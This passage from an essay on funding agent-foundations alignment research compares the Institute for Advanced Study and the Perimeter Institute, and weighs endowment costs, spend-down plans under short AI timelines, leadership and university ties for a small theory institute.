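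- **Recorded discussions.** Published debates show how experts object to an idea and what changes their minds, which finished papers usually leave out. Nobody seems to have measured whether newcomers learn to judge questions from them. They also have a cost, because Soares found that researchers thought more freely when they knew nothing would leave the room.
- **Apprenticeship.** Demski's teaching on tiling has already led to a paper with two of his students. The teacher needs first-hand experience, since Collins later reported that nobody learned to build the laser from a go-between. It also takes time from people like Demski, who have to raise their own salaries.
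- **Regular meetings.** In 2007 FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a mind onto a computer, and published a plan for the research a year later. In 2023 many of the original participants met again in Oxford with newer researchers to review the progress. The field is still small, but Sandberg says its activity has grown steadily.

Gaps in knowledge can last a long time when contact between scientists is poor. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian physicists' measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge and stresses the importance of personal contact.

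Newcomers to agent foundations can still learn from people who did the earlier work. A funder could pay former members of MIRI's team to spend a few weeks a year with newcomers, or pay someone to interview the people who worked on the private programme. MIRI would have to agree to the interviews, and it might refuse because of its old worry that alignment research could also help people build more powerful AI. An account of which approaches failed, without the technical details, would carry less of that risk, and another team could still learn from it where to be careful.

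## Could an endowed institute house this work?

A funder who paid former members of MIRI's team to teach for a few weeks a year would keep some of their know-how in use. An institute could do more, because experienced theorists and newcomers would work together for years. Mathematicians and theoretical physicists already have institutes like this. Some are partly funded by an endowment, a sum invested so that its yearly return pays for the work indefinitely.

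### Two institutes for pure theory

The philanthropists Louis Bamberger and Caroline Bamberger Fuld founded the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, in 1930. Its first director, Abraham Flexner, wanted its scholars to devote themselves to "pushing beyond the limits of human knowledge". The institute began with mathematics and classical studies and now also covers the natural sciences, history and social science.

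Mike Lazaridis, the creator of the BlackBerry phone, founded the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Waterloo, Ontario, in 1999. It is not part of a university. Its researchers started work in 2001 and moved into their own building in 2004. Henderson (2016), in *Perimeter Institute's research and social impacts get glowing review in KPMG report*, reports that the institute had received C$496.2 million in donations and other funding by then.

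| | Institute for Advanced Study | Perimeter Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Investments | $1.25 billion (June 2025) | C$469 million (March 2025) |
| Operating expenses | $92.7 million (year to June 2025) | C$36.0 million (year to July 2024) |
| Government grants, same year | $5.3 million | C$17.0 million |
| Private gifts, same year | $60.9 million, including private grants | C$5.0 million |
| Visitors | about 200 fellowships a year | 397 visitors in 2024/25 |

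According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants*, the institute took $61.9 million, two thirds of its operating expenses, from its endowment in the year to June 2025. The endowment earned $88.0 million, so without new gifts it would have grown by about 2%, at best roughly in line with inflation. Donors added another $46.0 million. Even an institute this rich keeps raising money, which is part of why its net assets grew from $760 million in 2014 to $1.32 billion in 2025.

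Perimeter depends much more on governments. Public grants covered 47% of its expenses in the year to July 2024 (Perimeter Institute, 2025). Without them, it would have had to withdraw about C$30 million from its investments, or 7% of their value, more than they could sustain for long. The institute says its current agreements provide C$34 million over five years from the federal government and C$36 million over three years from Ontario. Both will need renewing by 2029. It has also moved the end of its financial year to match the governments' calendar.

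### How they choose people and judge their work

Both institutes have far more visitors than permanent researchers. Perimeter Institute's *Research Community and Partnerships* lists 27 research faculty for 2024/25, plus 20 associates appointed jointly with seven Canadian universities. It also lists 48 eminent physicists who hold visiting chairs for renewable three-year terms, and 81 visiting fellows who can each spend up to six months a year there. All of these visitors keep their posts at their home institutions. An institute can therefore try out many people without having to dismiss anyone, and compete for the best of them when a faculty post opens.

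The faculty have little teaching and no duty to write grant applications. Perimeter also employs many postdoctoral researchers and lets them choose their own subjects instead of assigning them to a professor's project. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry that funds Perimeter, counted 59 of these postdocs in 2016–17 and 84 in 2019–20 (*Evaluations of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics and the Institute*, 2021).

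Outsiders review the institute as a whole. ISED's *Evaluation of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2017) explains that a committee of scientists from several countries assesses its progress and reports to the board. The government also evaluates the institute every few years. A young physicist can thus spend two years on an idea that fails without having to explain it to a funder, as long as the institute's overall record stays good. Among a hundred researchers, some will always have results to show, but a group of ten alignment theorists could go several years without any.

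A review committee would also be harder to assemble for alignment theory than for physics. Physicists at other universities can judge Perimeter's work, but few people outside agent foundations know that field well, as Open Philanthropy found in 2016. An institute might do better with a few outside mathematicians, philosophers and machine learning researchers who visited every year and got to know its unfinished work.

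### How productive are the members?

The evidence on output is favourable but weak. Canada ranked first in 2019 for the share of its physics papers among the most cited 1%, and ISED calculated that Canada would have ranked fourth without Perimeter's papers. A study by Germany's Max Planck Society placed Perimeter second in the world in theoretical physics.

These results don't show how much the institute adds to physics. Perimeter's postdocs came from 32 countries, and most of them would presumably have written good papers elsewhere. Attracting them is a clear gain for Canada, which is what ISED wanted to measure. A funder of alignment theory would care about the total amount of good research worldwide, so it would need to know what the same researchers would have produced in other jobs.

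In a survey for an earlier evaluation, between 55% and 71% of researchers, depending on their field, said their connection with Perimeter had improved their research. But they benefited from that connection, and ISED warns that people in this position may give favourable answers. The 2017 evaluation took its findings on research quality from a review that Perimeter had commissioned the year before. KPMG carried out the evaluation and appears to have written the review as well.

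The evaluators were largely unable to judge whether Perimeter was good value for money, because they found no institute similar enough for a fair comparison and many of the others' costs were hidden in the budgets of host universities. Perimeter spends a similar share of its money on administration as other research institutes do, but that share doesn't measure how much good physics each dollar buys. The comparison of Howard Hughes investigators with other biologists remains better evidence for patient funding, even though it concerned individual scientists at ordinary universities.

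### What twenty theorists would cost

An institute employing twenty researchers at a full cost of $250,000 each would spend $5 million a year. In the year to July 2024, Perimeter spent about C$265,000 (a little under US$200,000) per faculty member and postdoc on research and overheads, including visitors, assuming it still had 84 postdocs. Administration takes about a quarter of Perimeter's budget, and took between a quarter and a third of the Princeton institute's in 2024 and 2025. If it took a quarter here, $187,500 would remain for each researcher's salary, insurance, travel and guests, compared with the $144,000 a year Abram Demski requested to work from home.

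To pay $5 million a year for ever, the institute needs an endowment that keeps its value after inflation. If the investments return 7% and prices rise by 2.5%, it can spend about 4.5% a year. The Princeton institute budgeted 4.84% for 2025 and spent 5.12%. Trustees of the neighbouring university usually spend between 4% and 6.25%, according to *Princeton Alumni Weekly*'s *This Is How Princeton's Endowment Works*. Supporting the twenty theorists would take $125 million of capital at a 4% payout, or $100 million at 5%.

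Spending the capital takes much less. If the money has to last *T* years and earns a return *r* after inflation, the sum needed for a yearly cost *C* is

$$K = C\,\frac{1-(1+r)^{-T}}{r}$$

As *T* grows, this approaches *C*/*r*, the size of a permanent endowment. The table shows the capital, in millions of dollars, needed to fund $5 million a year.

| How long the money lasts | No return | 4% return | 5% return |
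|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| 10 years | 50 | 41 | 39 |
| 20 years | 100 | 68 | 62 |
| For ever | impossible | 125 | 100 |

Ten years of work would therefore cost $50 million if the money earns nothing, or about $40 million if a donor invests it sensibly. A permanent endowment of $125 million would exceed the roughly $81 million that the field's three main funds gave to all of AI safety in 2024.

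A single rich donor could fund a smaller group. About $19 million, invested at a 5% return, would support ten theorists for ten years. The two cryptocurrency gifts that MIRI received in 2021 totaled about $20 million.

### Why short timelines favour spending down

A permanent endowment saves most of its money for later generations, which is wasteful if the research will be useless once AI matches human ability. Suppose AI has about a 7.4% chance of reaching that point each year, which makes it 50% likely within nine years, the median answer when MIRI polled its researchers in 2023. A $125 million endowment that pays for twenty researchers a year would yield about 270 person-years of research before then, on average. If the institute instead spent the $125 million over ten years at a 4% return, it could pay for about 61 researchers at a time and would yield about 450 person-years.

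There aren't yet enough researchers to fill a large institute. Stephen McAleese counted 8 people in agent foundations in 2025, and 43 under the broadest definition of conceptual research. An institute that tried to hire sixty would have to take nearly all of them and then lower its standards. A donor would do better to fund ten or twenty people at first, plan to spend that money within about ten years, and keep the rest for something else.

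A fixed end brings back some of the trouble with short grants. Researchers could count on finishing a four-year project only if they began it in the first six years. The end date also makes the institute a less attractive employer. The Institute for Advanced Study lends its professors money to buy homes, with mortgages that run as late as 2054, and has set aside $19.6 million for benefits to retired staff. A professor with a permanent university post might not leave it for a job that will certainly end. The institute could ease these problems by deciding in the sixth or seventh year whether to raise more money, early enough for people to plan.

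The donor's terms also matter, because a permanent gift is hard to spend quickly. Donors have restricted about $814 million of the Princeton endowment, or 64%, and for $406 million of that, the original gifts must generally stay invested permanently. Roughly half of its investments are in hedge funds and partnerships that it can't leave immediately, and some it can't leave until after 2030. To respond to a change in timelines, an institute would need a gift without such conditions and investments it could sell easily, though those investments would probably earn less.

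### Feynman's complaint

The physicist Richard Feynman thought the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton was bad for the people who worked there. In his memoirs he describes the brilliant researchers he saw there in the 1940s, who had no classes to teach and no experimenters to talk to. When they ran out of ideas for a while, they felt guilty, and nothing around them prompted new ones. He thought that teaching gives a stuck researcher something useful to do, and that students' questions sometimes lead back to research.

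Perimeter has several protections against this. It runs a one-year master's course with the University of Waterloo and employs four teaching faculty. Its visitors bring problems from outside. Experimenters at the nearby Institute for Quantum Computing, which Lazaridis also founded, test ideas from Perimeter's theorists. Members of Perimeter's scientific committee praised these links with experiments, but warned the institute against getting involved in short-term practical work.

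Alignment theorists would have a harder time arranging this, because hardly anyone runs experiments that bear on the tiling problem or the off-switch problem. Placing the institute near researchers who study trained networks, such as those at Timaeus or Simplex, would help theorists who study concepts more than it would help Demski. Students would be easier to find, since AFFINE and Demski have already attracted some. A few months of teaching each year would also address the complaint that MIRI had become an echo chamber, if the students came from varied backgrounds.

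### Weak researchers and respectable subjects

An institute that gives everyone a permanent post can fill up with people who have stopped doing good work. If it had twenty permanent posts and careers lasted thirty years, a post would open about once every eighteen months. Giving fifteen of those posts five-year terms would raise that to about three openings a year.

The visiting system at Princeton and Waterloo would not be easy to copy for alignment research, because visitors there have permanent jobs to return to. Most alignment theorists don't, so losing a contract could end their work in the field. One solution is to follow the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which paid researchers for two more years after deciding to drop them. Another is to fill some places with logicians, economists and philosophers on leave from universities, who would cost little in the long run and could criticise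 the programme without having a stake in it.

Drift towards respectable subjects is harder to prevent. Perimeter deliberately pursues both orthodox and speculative approaches, but the governments that fund it and its evaluators notice citations, prizes and its place in world rankings. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers tend to take several years to gather citations. An endowment would free an institute from the need to please grant committees, but its members would still want other academics to respect them, and they would choose their successors.

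A founder could write the subject into the institute's charter, but that might tie researchers to questions that turn out to be wrong. FHI worked heavily on human enhancement at first, but concluded around 2010 that risks from AI and other catastrophes mattered more, and moved most of its effort there. Sandberg advises anyone who wants to start another FHI to ask first which important topics it should aim at, and to keep asking as knowledge changes. He also warns that organisations can lose their purpose and go on using resources that newer ones could use better. Naming the problem of alignment in the charter, but not agent foundations, and setting a date for the money to run out would guard against both dangers.

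### Who would lead it?

Finding a suitable leader could be a bigger obstacle for such an institute than finding money. People able to direct it would usually rather do the research themselves. The director would have to judge unfinished mathematics, recruit people whom universities wouldn't recognise, deal with donors, and sometimes tell a friend that an idea has failed. After MIRI dropped its agent foundations team, the team's members didn't settle on a leader or a shared agenda.

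Larger institutes divide leadership among several people. Perimeter has an executive director, a faculty chair and a chief fundraiser, and its board has the final say on how it develops. An institute of twenty could have a scientific director and a separate manager with equal standing. FHI's experience supports this division. In his letter of resignation, Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom was a good intellectual leader but a bad manager. The administrators kept the institute running through what Bostrom himself called "heroic efforts", and one of them worked 21- or 22-hour days for weeks. Sandberg adds that the best administrators also took part in research discussions, so the manager would need to understand the research as well as the accounts.

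### Inside a university or outside it

Oxford gave FHI things that money could hardly buy. Doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology joined its work, and the university's name protected the institute. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom called the university a "big creaky wheel" but thought FHI's oddities were safer from ridicule among people in academic gowns.

The university also controlled whom FHI could hire. Besides the freeze that began in 2020, Sandberg says that its rules made it impossible to appoint anyone without a conventional academic background, which in practice meant a postdoctoral post at an elite university. That rule would exclude John Wentworth, who has only an undergraduate degree, and probably several others who do this work. An endowment held by the university wouldn't have solved the problem, since FHI already had money it couldn't spend.

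Perimeter's compromise seems better suited to alignment theory. It owns its money and hires its own staff, while joint appointments and a shared master's course give it students and colleagues from universities. If a partner university ended the partnership, Perimeter would lose some associates but would still exist. It has to provide its own administrators, building and legal services, but twenty theorists could rent offices and would need far less space than Perimeter's 120,000 square feet.

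A new independent institute would start without a famous name. This would matter more to a logician who has to explain to a department why they want to spend a year there than to people who already know the field and would recognise Demski, Scott Garrabrant or Vanessa Kosoy on the staff.

### Plans and alternatives

AFFINE has come close to proposing an institute, as it hopes to create a hub for several research organisations. In 2026 it requested up to $1.6 million to support about ten people for eleven months. That is roughly $176,000 per person per year, well below the $250,000 assumed above, but those people were to be trainees and the plan covered only one year. AFFINE would need about ten times as much money, and several experienced theorists willing to join as employees, to offer what a ten-year institute could.

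Fiscal sponsorship costs less than an institute and can begin within months. On a budget of $5 million, a sponsor that kept 10% of donations for administration would take $500,000, while an institute that spent a quarter of its budget on administration would use $1.25 million. Sponsorship suits people with no shared agenda, but it brings in no money and gives no one the authority to hire. It would work well as a first stage if the sponsor let researchers later move to an institute with their grants.

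Governments have more money than any of these groups, and they will pay for pure theory for a long time, as Canada has. It has funded Perimeter since 2002, always for a few years at a time. Officials and managers whom ISED interviewed thought that public support reassured other donors and researchers. Canada could also point to returns such as skilled graduates, a reputation in physics and the companies around Waterloo.

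A government would have less to show for funding alignment theory, because a theory that made AI safer would benefit every country, whichever one had paid. Britain funds alignment research anyway through its Alignment Project, which has over £15 million, enough to run a twenty-person institute for nearly four years at about $1.30 to the pound. But it spends the money on separate projects, none of which gives a theorist a job that outlasts the project. A private founder with $20 million could open a ten-person institute without waiting for a government to change its approach. After five years, when there would be some work to judge, the founder could ask a government to share the cost of extending it.
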